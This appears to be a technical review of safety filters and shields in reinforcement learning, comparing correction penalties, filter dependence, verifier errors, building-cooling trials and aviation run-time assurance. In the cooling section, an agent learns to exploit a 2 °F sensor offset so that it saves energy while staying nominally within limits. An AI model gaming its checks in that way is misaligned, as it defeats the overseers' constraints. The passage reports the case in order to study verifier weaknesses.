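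Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones reduced interventions even without a penalty. Intervention rates were 23% for continuous PPO, 2% for discrete PPO, 12% for TD3 and 5% for SAC, all far below the rates for projection. This fits the earlier argument that random replacement discourages unsafe proposals. Adding the penalty improved continuous PPO's reward from −0.39 to −0.28, but made no difference for SAC and slightly lowered TD3's reward.

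Penalizing interventions can make them less frequent without increasing reward. When the filter used a fallback controller, the penalty cut continuous PPO's intervention rate from 27% to 8%, but the average reward changed from −0.27 to −0.31, a difference well within the standard deviation of 0.11.

Which action the learner stored could matter more than the penalty. With random replacement and no penalty, storing the executed action instead of the agent's proposal lowered discrete PPO's reward from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised the intervention rate from 2% to 82%. PPO is on-policy, so it learns poorly from actions chosen by the filter. TD3 is off-policy, and its reward was almost the same with either action stored.

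Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, but warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning. Both of their tasks reward the agent for staying near a point deep inside the safe set, so the penalty and the task reward encourage much the same behavior.

### How the size of the penalty matters

A penalty that grows with the size of the correction gives an agent with continuous actions a direction in which to improve. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Price-Based Demand Response*, Markgraf and Althoff (2023) found that such penalties often worked better than constant ones or none. Markgraf and colleagues later tested a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions.

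The experiments used four tasks. The first two were balancing a pendulum and balancing a quadrotor, as in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments. In the third, a simple robot had to find the shortest path to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which was always in the way. The fourth was to run a building's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the indoor temperature near a target and always between 18 and 24 degrees.

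They trained agents with TD3, whose policy is deterministic, and A2C, whose policy is stochastic. They trained each configuration seven times and tested each run on ten random seeds. The table gives the average return when the filter is part of the environment. Returns closer to zero are again better.

| Task | Algorithm | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
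| Pendulum | TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Pendulum | A2C | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| Quadrotor | TD3 | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Quadrotor | A2C | −66.1 | −50.5 | −52.8 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| Navigation | TD3 | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| Navigation | A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
| Energy | TD3 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |
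| Energy | A2C | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

In the pendulum experiments, the effect of the penalty depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Without a penalty, A2C performed very badly, with a return of −177.1 and about 170 filter interventions per episode. A penalty weight of 0.5 reduced interventions to about one in two episodes and improved the return to −24.6. No other penalty in the table helped as much. But a weight of 1 lost more than half of the improvement in return, and a weight of 2 lost most of it.

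TD3, by contrast, triggered the filter only about once per 100 pendulum episodes even without a penalty. A penalty therefore had almost nothing to correct, but every penalty weight still lowered the average return.

The scale of the rewards may be part of the reason. The pendulum's command can range from −8 to 8, and with a weight of 1, correcting it by 4 adds a penalty of 16. Holding the pendulum at an angle of 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, adds a penalty of only 0.09 per step. With the published formulas, one such correction therefore reduces the reward as much as about 180 steps at that angle. Early in training, when exploration causes many corrections, the agent may learn far more about avoiding corrections than about balancing.

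On the quadrotor, every penalty weight helped A2C by a similar amount, and the three larger weights helped TD3. TD3's gain is less certain than it appears in the table. Its return improved by 6.6 at a weight of 2, but the standard deviation was 6.8 without the penalty and 11.8 with it. The improvement is about four standard errors if the 70 test results in each group are independent, but only about 1.3 if most of the variation is between the seven training runs.

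Larger penalties did the most harm in the navigation task, where the shortest safe path runs close to an obstacle. With A2C, the return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −56.1 at a penalty weight of 2, and the filter's interventions rose from 57 to 100 per episode. Interventions can rise because the penalty depends on the squared size of each correction. Ten corrections of 0.1 give a tenth of the penalty of one correction of 1, so an agent can lower its total penalty while the filter intervenes more often.

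On the energy task, raising the weight of the correction penalty to 2 reduced interventions for both algorithms but moved their returns in opposite directions. A2C's interventions fell from 17.5 to 2.2 per episode, and its return improved slightly. TD3's interventions fell from 17.2 to zero, but its return worsened from −16.1 to −20.9. The TD3 result shows that a penalty that in theory doesn't reduce task performance can still lead training to a worse policy.

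Markgraf and colleagues' main charts show only the best of the four penalty weights for each method, which makes penalties look better than they would to an engineer who has to choose a weight in advance. Picking the best of four noisy results also tends to show a gain even when there is none. In the navigation task, TD3's best weight improved the return by only 1.5, with a standard deviation of about 20. Markgraf and colleagues call training without a penalty a strong baseline when the filter is part of the environment, particularly in tasks where the right weight is hard to find.

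### Filters built into the policy

Penalties helped more consistently when the filter was the last layer of a deterministic policy, where action aliasing does more harm. Markgraf and colleagues compared a penalty on the distance between the proposed and executed actions with their second critic, which predicts future corrections. The table shows the average returns for TD3, using the best of the four weights for each remedy.

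| Task | Filter in environment, no penalty | Filter in policy, no penalty | Filter in policy, distance penalty | Filter in policy, second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, moving the filter into the policy made the results much worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. Both remedies improved the return on every task. The energy results for the distance penalty may be unreliable, because the published tables give identical figures for TD3 and A2C, probably due to a copying error.

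The second critic did better on the balancing and energy tasks, where the best actions often lie inside the safe set. The distance penalty did better in navigation, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary.

A higher return did not necessarily mean far fewer interventions. On the quadrotor, the best distance penalty raised the return from −66.3 to −49.3 but reduced the filter's interventions only from 200 to about 193 per episode. With the second critic, the filter intervened about 135 times per episode.

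Building the filter into the policy multiplied training time by 3.6 on the navigation task and by about 12 on the quadrotor and energy tasks, because the learner has to differentiate through the projection. Penalizing the reward instead added almost no training time.

The distance penalty has another advantage with A2C. Markgraf and colleagues apply it to the policy's average proposal rather than to the noisy action the agent tries, so the agent isn't penalized for corrections caused by exploration alone. On the pendulum, returns were between −7.1 and −8.0 at all four weights, whereas the best return with a reward penalty was −24.6. In navigation, the distance penalty still lowered the return, but by less than the reward penalty did at the three larger weights. Both results fit the earlier analysis, in which a penalty does harm mainly because noise keeps pushing proposals over the limit.

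### Chattering and the drone experiments

Engineers have a name, chattering, for the jerky motion that repeated corrections can cause.

Suppose a robot must not cross a line at the one-metre mark but earns more reward the closer it gets to it. Trained without a filter, the robot learned to move forward 10 centimetres, the maximum, at every step. With the filter on, when the robot is at 95 centimetres, another forward step would take it over the line, so the filter substitutes a fallback action that moves it back 10 centimetres. At 85 centimetres, the filter allows the forward step, and the robot returns to 95. The robot alternates between these two positions indefinitely, so the filter corrects every other step and the robot's average position is 90 centimetres.

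A projecting filter would let the robot move the last 5 centimetres to the line and then hold it there. But a drone has momentum, so even a projecting filter may have to brake sharply near a boundary. If the policy then pushes outwards, the filter has to brake again.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried three changes to training that might help a drone policy work better with its filter. They filtered the agent's actions during training, penalised the agent when the filter corrected it, and started each episode from a state in which the filter could keep the drone safe. The last change avoids episodes in which the drone starts too close to a boundary, or moving too fast, for any command to save it.

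The table gives returns for the simulated figure-eight flight, where the maximum over 250 steps is 250. The last column converts each return to the constant distance from the moving reference point that would produce it.

| Training | Return | Equivalent constant distance |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up A: no filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 33 cm |
| Set-up D: no filter, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 29 cm |
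| Set-up C: filter and correction penalty, α = 1 | 214.1 | 28 cm |
| Set-up C: filter and correction penalty, α = 100 | 202.4 | 32 cm |

Training with the filter and a correction penalty of weight 1 raised the return by 13.9, or about 7%, over set-up A. But the two set-ups differ in both the filter and the penalty, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The return was only 3.8, or less than 2%, higher than with the best violation penalty.

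The choice of weight mattered more. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 lowered the return by 11.7, about three times the advantage over the best violation penalty. The earlier analysis of noise predicts this kind of loss on a path that approaches and crosses the boundary.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew their policies on a real Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor. According to Markgraf and colleagues, these flights confirmed that penalties proportional to the correction often lead to better performance than constant penalties or none. The flights matter because the other comparisons of filtered agents with and without a penalty used only simulation, where the filter's model can match the simulated machine almost exactly.

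### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from different baselines. In Alshiekh et al., a shielded car outperformed an unshielded car that kept crashing, which shows the benefit of the shield but doesn't test a correction penalty. An agent trained in set-up A first encounters the filter at deployment, so an agent trained with the filter may do better even if the penalty has no effect. Krasowski et al. and Markgraf et al. isolated the effect of the penalty by comparing set-ups B and C in detail, with mixed results.

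The type of learner also matters. Alshiekh and colleagues' grid-world robot stored a separate value for every move, so it could learn that one move was bad without changing its estimate of any other. It also had only four moves to choose from. A neural network with continuous actions has to infer the value of untried actions from those it has tried, so the slope of a growing penalty is more useful to it. This may be why such penalties helped some neural agents, while the grid-world robot did better without one.

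Even without a penalty, some filters discourage unsafe proposals more than others. With random replacement, an unsafe proposal usually reduces the agent's task reward, so adding a penalty has less effect. Projection often gives the agent nearly the action it proposed, and several of Krasowski and colleagues' agents kept proposing unsafe actions on about half of all steps.

The effect of a penalty weight depends on the scale of the rewards and actions. A weight of 2 was harmful on Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum but gave TD3 its best return on their quadrotor. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' weight of 1 worked well with a reward of at most 1 per step, but it would have a different effect in a task with rewards in the hundreds. An engineer who changes the units of the action, for example from newtons to millinewtons, also has to rescale the weight.

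The effect of penalties also depended on the task. They helped most clearly on the quadrotor balancing tasks, where the goal lies inside the safe set, and did the most damage in navigation, where the agent has to pass close to an obstacle. Balancing tasks are common in this research because their safe sets are relatively easy to compute, so published averages may make penalties look more useful than they would be in traffic or racing.

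Tuning may also have affected the results. Markgraf and colleagues tuned each learning algorithm on the tasks without a filter, then used the same settings for every filtered version. This treats the filtered methods equally, but the settings may suit some of them better than others. For example, the A2C agent trained without a penalty failed on the pendulum, but it might have learned to balance it with a different learning rate or more exploration.

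## What happens when the verifier is removed or makes mistakes

If a verifier catches every unsafe proposal, the number of them does not affect safety. But real verifiers miss some, and engineers sometimes want to switch a verifier off because it is slow or too cautious. In either case, safety terms in the reward might protect the system by making the agent's proposals safer.

### How unsafe proposals and misses combine

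Suppose a share $u$ of the agent's proposals is unsafe, and the verifier wrongly passes a share $m$ of those. Over $N$ steps, the expected number of unsafe actions that get through is

$$N \times u \times m$$

If 20% of an agent's proposals are unsafe and the verifier misses one in 10,000 of them, the agent commits 20 violations per million steps. If a correction penalty lowers the share of unsafe proposals to 0.1%, the rate falls to 0.1 violations per million steps. Achieving the same rate without the penalty would require a verifier that misses only one in two million unsafe proposals.

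This calculation assumes that the miss rate stays the same when the agent changes, but it may not. In a million steps, the first agent makes 200,000 unsafe proposals, and the verifier misses 20. Suppose all 20 come from one situation that the verifier always misjudges. A correction penalty discourages the proposals that the verifier catches, but gives the agent no reason to avoid that situation. The total may fall to 1,000 unsafe proposals, including the same 20 misses. The miss rate would then rise from one in 10,000 to one in 50, while the number of violations stayed the same.

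Shared sensors can have a similar effect. If the agent and the verifier rely on the same camera and it misses a pedestrian, the agent may propose to drive on, and the verifier would approve it.

Safer proposals help most when the verifier fails for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices, such as a software crash. Suppose a verifier that checks 50 actions per second stops working for one second. If each proposal has a 20% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, at least one unsafe action is almost certain to get through. If each has a 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one gets through is about 5%.

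### Switching off the filter

Removing the filter completely is a harsher test of a policy's reliance on it than an occasional miss. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their simulated drone policies with and without the filter. The maximum return is again 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up A: no filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Set-up D: violation penalty, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
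| Set-up C: filter and correction penalty, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Set-up C: filter and correction penalty, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Set-up C: filter and correction penalty, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Set-up C: filter and correction penalty, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policies trained with the two smaller weights flew well with the filter on and failed with it off. A drone would earn a return of 11.2 by staying about 1.25 metres from the moving reference point throughout. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered the return by 3.4 points with the filter on and raised it by almost 180 with the filter off. An engineer who tuned the weight for filtered performance would have chosen 1 and seen no sign of how much the policy depended on the filter.

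Every policy broke the constraints once the filter was off, including those with higher returns, although larger penalties of either kind made violations less frequent. Set-up A's return rose without the filter because the reference point leaves the permitted space and an unfiltered drone can follow it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter even after training with a correction penalty. Their table has no unfiltered result for set-up B, so their closest test of a performance-only reward behind a filter is the one with the smallest penalty weight.

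Hamilton and colleagues did test set-up B in this way. They trained 880 agents on the pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, with ten random seeds per configuration, and tested each agent 100 times after training. They found that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. On the pendulum, agents trained with PPO succeeded every time with and without the filter, whether or not training had penalised interventions. The docking results for PPO, with a filter that simulates a backup controller, were more varied.

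| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, the penalty halved the drop in success when the filter was removed, partly because the penalised agents did worse with the filter on. In three dimensions, the penalised agents didn't need the filter. The unpenalised agents did badly with and without it, which suggests that they had learned the task poorly rather than come to depend on the filter.

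Each success rate comes from ten training runs, so one more run that learned to dock could raise it by ten percentage points, and the difference between 34% and 46% may be due to chance. Hamilton and colleagues attribute dependence largely to the random seed, though they saw it less often in agents trained with the penalty. They leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work, but the drone results suggest that it matters a lot.

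How much agents relied on their filter also depended on its type. The agents that did best after the filter was removed had trained with one that compares the state with a predefined safe set and hands over to a backup controller at the last moment. Hamilton and colleagues think this late intervention lets the agent explore more varied situations. Filters that make small corrections earlier keep it away from the boundary, so it collects more near-duplicate data.

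Across all of Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, set-up D, which used a violation penalty and no filter in training, was consistently among the best when the filter was off. They recommend set-up C if training itself has to be safe.

### Penalties for blocked actions in Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) found a similar advantage for agents that had experienced real failures. They used a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all its own apples first or make the other snake crash into it. At each crossing, a shield calculates the risk that each available corridor will lead to a collision within the next several steps, and blocks those whose risk exceeds a threshold.

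One agent's reward encouraged it to take risks to cut off its opponent. The agent received 10 for each apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. Some versions trained with an "informed" shield, which gave the learner a reward of −100 for every corridor the shield blocked, whether or not the agent had tried to enter it. The table shows wins in 1,000 games after training. All tests with a shield used the 1% threshold.

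| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 906 | 698 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 919 | 776 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 925 | 741 |

The four agents performed almost equally well with the shield on. When it was removed, the penalty for blocked corridors closed less than half the gap in wins between the agent trained with an ordinary shield and the one trained without a shield. Wins are an imperfect measure of safety because a snake can also lose by eating its apples too slowly, but the collision counts also favoured the agent trained without a shield.

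That agent's reward had a safety term that subtracted 100 for every defeat, including defeats by collision, so its training resembled set-up D. The shielded agents had the same term, but a strict shield prevented the collisions that would have triggered it.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed shield's penalty was hard to learn from because it applied to actions that might cause a crash several steps later, whereas an unshielded snake is penalised immediately when it hits something. The threshold also affected what the agent learned. For a more cautious agent, which earned its reward mainly from apples, the informed shield with the 1% threshold greatly reduced collisions in unshielded games. With the 50% threshold, the shield penalised only very risky corridors, and the agent learned little about safety.

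### Gradual removal

Engineers can remove the shield before training ends and let the agent adapt, instead of using a penalty to simulate the shield's absence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of doing this in six grid worlds where the agent has incomplete information about its situation. The shield masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so there are no corrections to penalize.

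The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. The shield was always on for the first 1,000, then was either switched off completely or, in a second version, kept active with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations across the six worlds, with at most one per episode.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
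| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Violations are few during gradual removal partly because the shield is still protecting the agent, so the count after training is better evidence of what the agent has learned. As the shield is gradually removed, an unsafe action occasionally gets through and the agent experiences the result. In some of the worlds it then loses 1,000 points of reward, and in others the episode simply ends. Gradual removal therefore still depends on real violations, but needs far fewer of them than training without a shield.

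Even agents whose shield was removed suddenly did better than agents that never had one, which seems to contradict the Snake results. One difference is that Carr and colleagues kept training their agents after removing the shield. Another is that the grid worlds are hard to learn without a shield, because rewards are rare. In a maze full of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but with one it survived and reached the exit after about 47. The shield helped the agent find the reward, whereas the Snake agent could learn the game well without one.

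Carr and colleagues propose removing a shield when it is too cautious and the outcomes it prevents are unfortunate but not critical. Even five violations after training would be unacceptable if each one destroyed a robot.

### Training an agent to work without a filter

Some researchers plan from the start to use the filter only in training. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *CBF-RL* for humanoid robots. A run-time filter is difficult to use on these robots because they have little computing power to spare and imprecise estimates of their own state.

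The filter relies on a control barrier function $h$, which measures the margin of safety. In their navigation task, $h$ is the distance from a simulated robot at position $q$ to the nearest obstacle or wall. The robot's velocity $v$ must satisfy

$$\nabla h(q)^{\top} v \ge -\kappa\, h(q)$$

The left side is the rate at which the distance grows, and the designer chooses the constant $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from a wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to half a metre per second. The filter replaces a velocity that violates this constraint with the nearest one that satisfies it. Because there is only one linear constraint, a simple formula gives that velocity, so the filter doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

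The reward also includes a correction penalty. In the navigation task, a correction of size $d$ lowers the reward by

$$100\left(d + 1 - e^{-d^2/0.25}\right)$$

The correction penalty is a far stronger safety term than the collision penalty. A correction of 0.1 subtracts about 14 from the reward and a correction of 0.5 subtracts about 113, while hitting an obstacle subtracts only 1. Moving straight towards the goal at full speed adds 20 per step.

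Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the agent and measured how often each reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and correction penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Correction penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The correction penalty made almost no difference with the filter on, but it raised success by 54 percentage points with the filter off. The agent trained behind the filter without a correction penalty then did worse than the agent trained with neither. Every version's reward included a collision penalty of 1, but an agent behind the filter had little chance to learn from it.

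The penalty also accounts for nearly all of the benefit in unfiltered tests. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 environments. Training with the filter helped more when random disturbances pushed the robot. Agents trained with both the penalty and the filter succeeded in 91.7% of these unfiltered tests, compared with 87.6% for agents trained with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training.

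The penalty may have worked better here than in Snake partly because the barrier leaves a margin. The filter begins to limit the robot's speed well before contact, so a trained agent can break the rule slightly without hitting anything. The penalty also grows with the size of the correction, whereas the one in Snake was constant.

Removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. These results show only that the agent had learned most of the filter's behaviour, though Yang and colleagues describe it as having internalised safety. They prove that their filter keeps the simulated motion close to the barrier condition when time steps are short, but the proof does not cover the trained network without the filter.

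They then transferred policies trained in simulation to a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. Without a run-time filter, the robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the method failed to do. But the researchers had also changed other terms in the stair-climbing reward, including those for foot height and foot force, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety terms. They report no failure rates for the robot tests, so the tests are best read as demonstrations.

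In other tasks, a reward has been a poorer substitute for a filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains agents to choose both a control command and how long to keep it in force. Longer intervals save communication, and the reward also encourages the agent to keep the system stable. When the researchers disabled both the filter and the penalty for triggering it, the average interval fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on a cart that balances a pole, and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds on a quadrotor. Both systems also strayed much further from their targets. Because the test removed the filter and the penalty together, it does not show how well the agents would have performed with the penalty alone.

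### When the verifier approves an unsafe action

A correction penalty can only teach the agent about dangers that the verifier detects. In the three-action example, action C earns 25 and then causes failure, while choosing B forever earns 20. If the verifier wrongly classifies C as safe, the best policy under a performance-only reward is to choose C immediately, just as it would be without a verifier. Adding a correction penalty of any size doesn't change this, because the verifier never corrects C.

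The penalty does help if the verifier makes its mistakes at random. Suppose it misses C with probability $m$ and otherwise executes B, and each correction costs $c$. Always proposing C is then worse than always proposing B if

$$c > \frac{5m}{1-m}$$

If the verifier misses one proposal in a hundred, a penalty slightly above 0.05 is enough. If it misses half, the penalty must exceed 5. As the miss rate approaches 100%, the required penalty grows without limit.

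By contrast, a violation penalty greater than 5 makes B the better choice at any miss rate, as it is when there is no filter. But the agent learns this only by experiencing a failure. At a miss rate of one in 10,000, it would have to propose C 10,000 times on average to fail once. The two penalties therefore complement each other, because a correction penalty gives frequent feedback where the verifier is right, while a violation penalty gives feedback where it is wrong, most often where it is consistently wrong.

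This only works if something other than the verifier detects the violation. A contact sensor can register a collision even when the verifier's map showed free space. If the training software uses the verifier's model to decide what counts as a violation, it misses the same violations the verifier does. A simulator can also share the verifier's errors. If both overestimate a road's grip, the simulated car always stops in time, and neither penalty teaches the agent to brake earlier.

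Training can also make a verifier's mistakes more dangerous. An agent with a performance-only reward explores until it finds actions that earn high reward, and an unsafe action that the verifier wrongly approves may earn more than any safe one. If the agent learns to propose that action, the verifier's miss rate will be higher than the rate engineers measured on random proposals.

### Filters that make mistakes

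In *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023) kept a collision penalty in the reward alongside an imperfect shield. Their four-legged robot leads a person by a rigid harness. The shield predicts where the robot and the person will be after the next step, checks that area with a laser scanner, and blocks actions that could cause a collision. The shield sometimes fails, even in simulation, because the scanner has blind spots.

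Kim and colleagues trained some agents with a partial shield, which made risky actions less likely but did not rule them out, so the agents still collided sometimes and learned from the penalty. In simulated tests with noisy sensors and a full shield, an agent trained with a medium-strength partial shield completed 84% of episodes without a collision, compared with 72% for an agent trained without a shield. An agent with no shield in training or testing completed 52%. Training with a full shield failed to converge, which Kim and colleagues attribute to too little exploration.

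The advantage of the partial shield is uncertain. Training with a nearly full shield gave 68% and training with a very weak one gave 64%, both worse than training without a shield. All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests 25 test episodes per configuration. If so, the difference between 84% and 72% is three episodes. The experiment shows that a shield is useful despite sensor errors, but not how much the collision penalty adds, because every version included the penalty.

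A filter that is itself a neural network can also misjudge which situations are safe. In the Safety Gymnasium tests by Oh and colleagues, two versions of the filter used the same learned fallback policy but checked safety differently. One used a neural network to predict whether the situation was safe, and it let some violations through, though fewer than the unfiltered baselines had. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came to a stop safely. It had no violations, and on one of the two tasks, agents trained with it also earned clearly higher returns. The improvement came from a better check rather than a change to the agent's reward, but the check needs an accurate simulator at run time.

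A filter's structure can matter as much as its training. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared three filters on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They added noise to the commands of a standard controller and counted the steps on which the cart broke a safety limit. At the highest noise level, the unfiltered controller broke a limit on 85% of steps. An ordinary neural network trained as a filter reduced this to 9.6%. A conventional filter based on a model of the cart failed because it could not find a feasible action. The researchers' own filter, a network built to imitate the steps of an optimisation solver, had no violations.

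The conventional filter could do harm. When the cart had to follow a moving target at a lower noise level, it violated its constraints on 23% of steps without a filter and 68% with the conventional one. Yin and colleagues explain that a filter which looks only a short way ahead can steer the system into states from which it can't recover. The filter also used a simplified linear model of the cart, while the simulation did not. In such a case, removing the verifier would make the system safer, and a correction penalty would train the agent to choose actions that a faulty verifier accepts.

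The new filter's structure also lets users check after training whether it will keep the system safe from every permitted state and for every possible proposal. This check assumes known linear dynamics and an exact solution to the filter's optimisation problem. The simulated cart is nonlinear, so its record of no violations is a test result rather than a guarantee. With 100 episodes per test, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

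### Improving the verifier instead

These results support the argument that engineers should spend their effort on the verifier rather than on safety terms. Improving the verifier can remove its blind spots, which a correction penalty can't do. A better verifier also protects every agent that uses it, whereas each new agent must be trained with the penalty and may need its own penalty weight. Researchers who found that penalties reduce agents' reliance on the filter often still advise keeping it. Könighofer and colleagues conclude from the Snake games that agents need the shield after training, whether or not they trained with one.

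It is hard to show that a verifier is good enough. To establish with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one unsafe proposal in two million, engineers would need to test it on about six million unsafe proposals without a miss. Those proposals would have to resemble the ones the trained agent makes. By contrast, about 3,000 independent steps without an unsafe proposal are enough to show that the agent makes them on fewer than 0.1% of steps. However, engineers need an independent check to count unsafe proposals, because a log of the verifier's interventions omits the ones it missed.

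Improving the verifier may also move safety terms into the verifier's own reward rather than eliminate them. Yin and colleagues trained their filter with a reward that penalises violations and unnecessary changes to the controller's commands. The designer still had to choose how heavily to penalise violations, but in the filter's reward instead of the agent's. The advantage is that the agent's task reward can't outweigh the penalty.

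Engineers can also use both safety terms and a verifier, and in some tasks this barely reduces performance. The correction penalty in CBF-RL did not lower success with the filter on, and the drone policy with a weight of 10 came within 2% of the best filtered return. Where safe paths run close to obstacles, as in the navigation task described earlier, adding safety terms to protect against verifier failures can reduce performance much more.

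## Deployed controllers and research programmes built around a verifier

Two teams that deployed learned controllers have published their reward functions. One team cooled two large buildings with no safety term in the reward. The other flew a controller on a satellite and added a safety term to the reward shortly after the first test in orbit. Aviation engineers and the British research programme Safeguarded AI have focused on the verifier and specified much less about the reward.

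### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a maker of building controls. The trials took place at a university campus and at a site with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent chose settings for the plant that chills water for air conditioning, such as target temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

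That reward contains nothing about comfort or safe operation, so on its own it would be highest with the plant switched off. The constraints cover everything else the building needs. Fifty-nine apply to the settings themselves, and the software can check them directly. Another 24 apply to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the chilled water, which the software has to predict.

At each decision, the software generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that meet the 59 constraints. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use and the 24 readings for each combination over the next 15 minutes. If a reading must stay below a limit $u$, a combination survives only if

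$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose the water must stay below 45 °F, about 7 °C, and the networks predict 44.5 °F on average. The combination passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 degrees, but not if it is 0.8. The software usually picks the survivor with the lowest predicted energy use, again adjusted for uncertainty, and on 5% of decisions it explores a less certain one that looks promising.

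This is a form of action masking, so a correction penalty would have nothing to charge and action aliasing can't occur.

Luo and colleagues considered penalties but avoided them for practical reasons, whereas researchers working on self-driving cars have argued against them on grounds of variance. A penalty would have suited the sensor constraints, since small violations were acceptable, but the team found it very hard to obtain specific penalty values. Training a policy network to respect so many constraints would also have required carefully tuning the trade-offs between them.

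Leaving out the penalties moved much of this work to the constraints. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list all such situations in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. Others prohibited settings that the old rule-based controller was using. After comparing the two controllers' decisions, the team relaxed these constraints, which made the filter more permissive.

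The old controller also served as the fallback. It took over if no combination passed the checks or if the agent broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, and staff could switch to it at any time. Luo and colleagues mention that the agent was sometimes "kicked out", but they don't say how many times.

During each three-month trial, the agent and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and discarded the two hours after each switch. The agent used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the other site. It met the sensor constraints about as often as the old controller, which also broke some of them.

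These savings are relative to the old rules, and the trials included no agent with safety terms in its reward for comparison. Luo and colleagues explain that they could not test variants of their method because each would have needed a long run under changing conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but classifies them as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

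The trials also revealed weaknesses in a verifier that learns from data. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so early versions of the networks learned to predict from the state of the building alone. Their average error was low, but such a network predicts the same water temperature for every combination of settings, so a filter built on it would pass all of them or none. The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected.

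In a second example, the sensor in a chiller sometimes read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe. The limit of 45 °F applied to the main pipe, so the agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which made the main pipe's sensor read 45 °F. This was within the rules and saved energy. But if the main pipe's sensor had been reading too low, the agent would have exceeded the real limit by saving energy in the same way, and the filter would have allowed it.

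### Run-time assurance in aviation

Run-time assurance in aviation usually involves two controllers. A complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify flies the aircraft, while a monitor checks that a simple, trusted controller could still rescue it. If a rescue is about to become impossible, the system switches to the simple controller.

The difficult part is timing the switch. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second straight towards a boundary, and its recovery controller can only turn away at a bank angle of 45 degrees. The radius of the turn is

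$$R = \frac{v^2}{g\tan 45^\circ} = \frac{900}{9.8} \approx 92 \text{ metres}$$

If the monitor checks once a second and the turn takes another second to begin, the drone can cover 60 metres before it starts turning. The monitor must therefore hand over control if the drone is within 152 metres of the boundary at any check. The calculation depends on the drone's speed and the recovery manoeuvre, but not on how the complex controller works.

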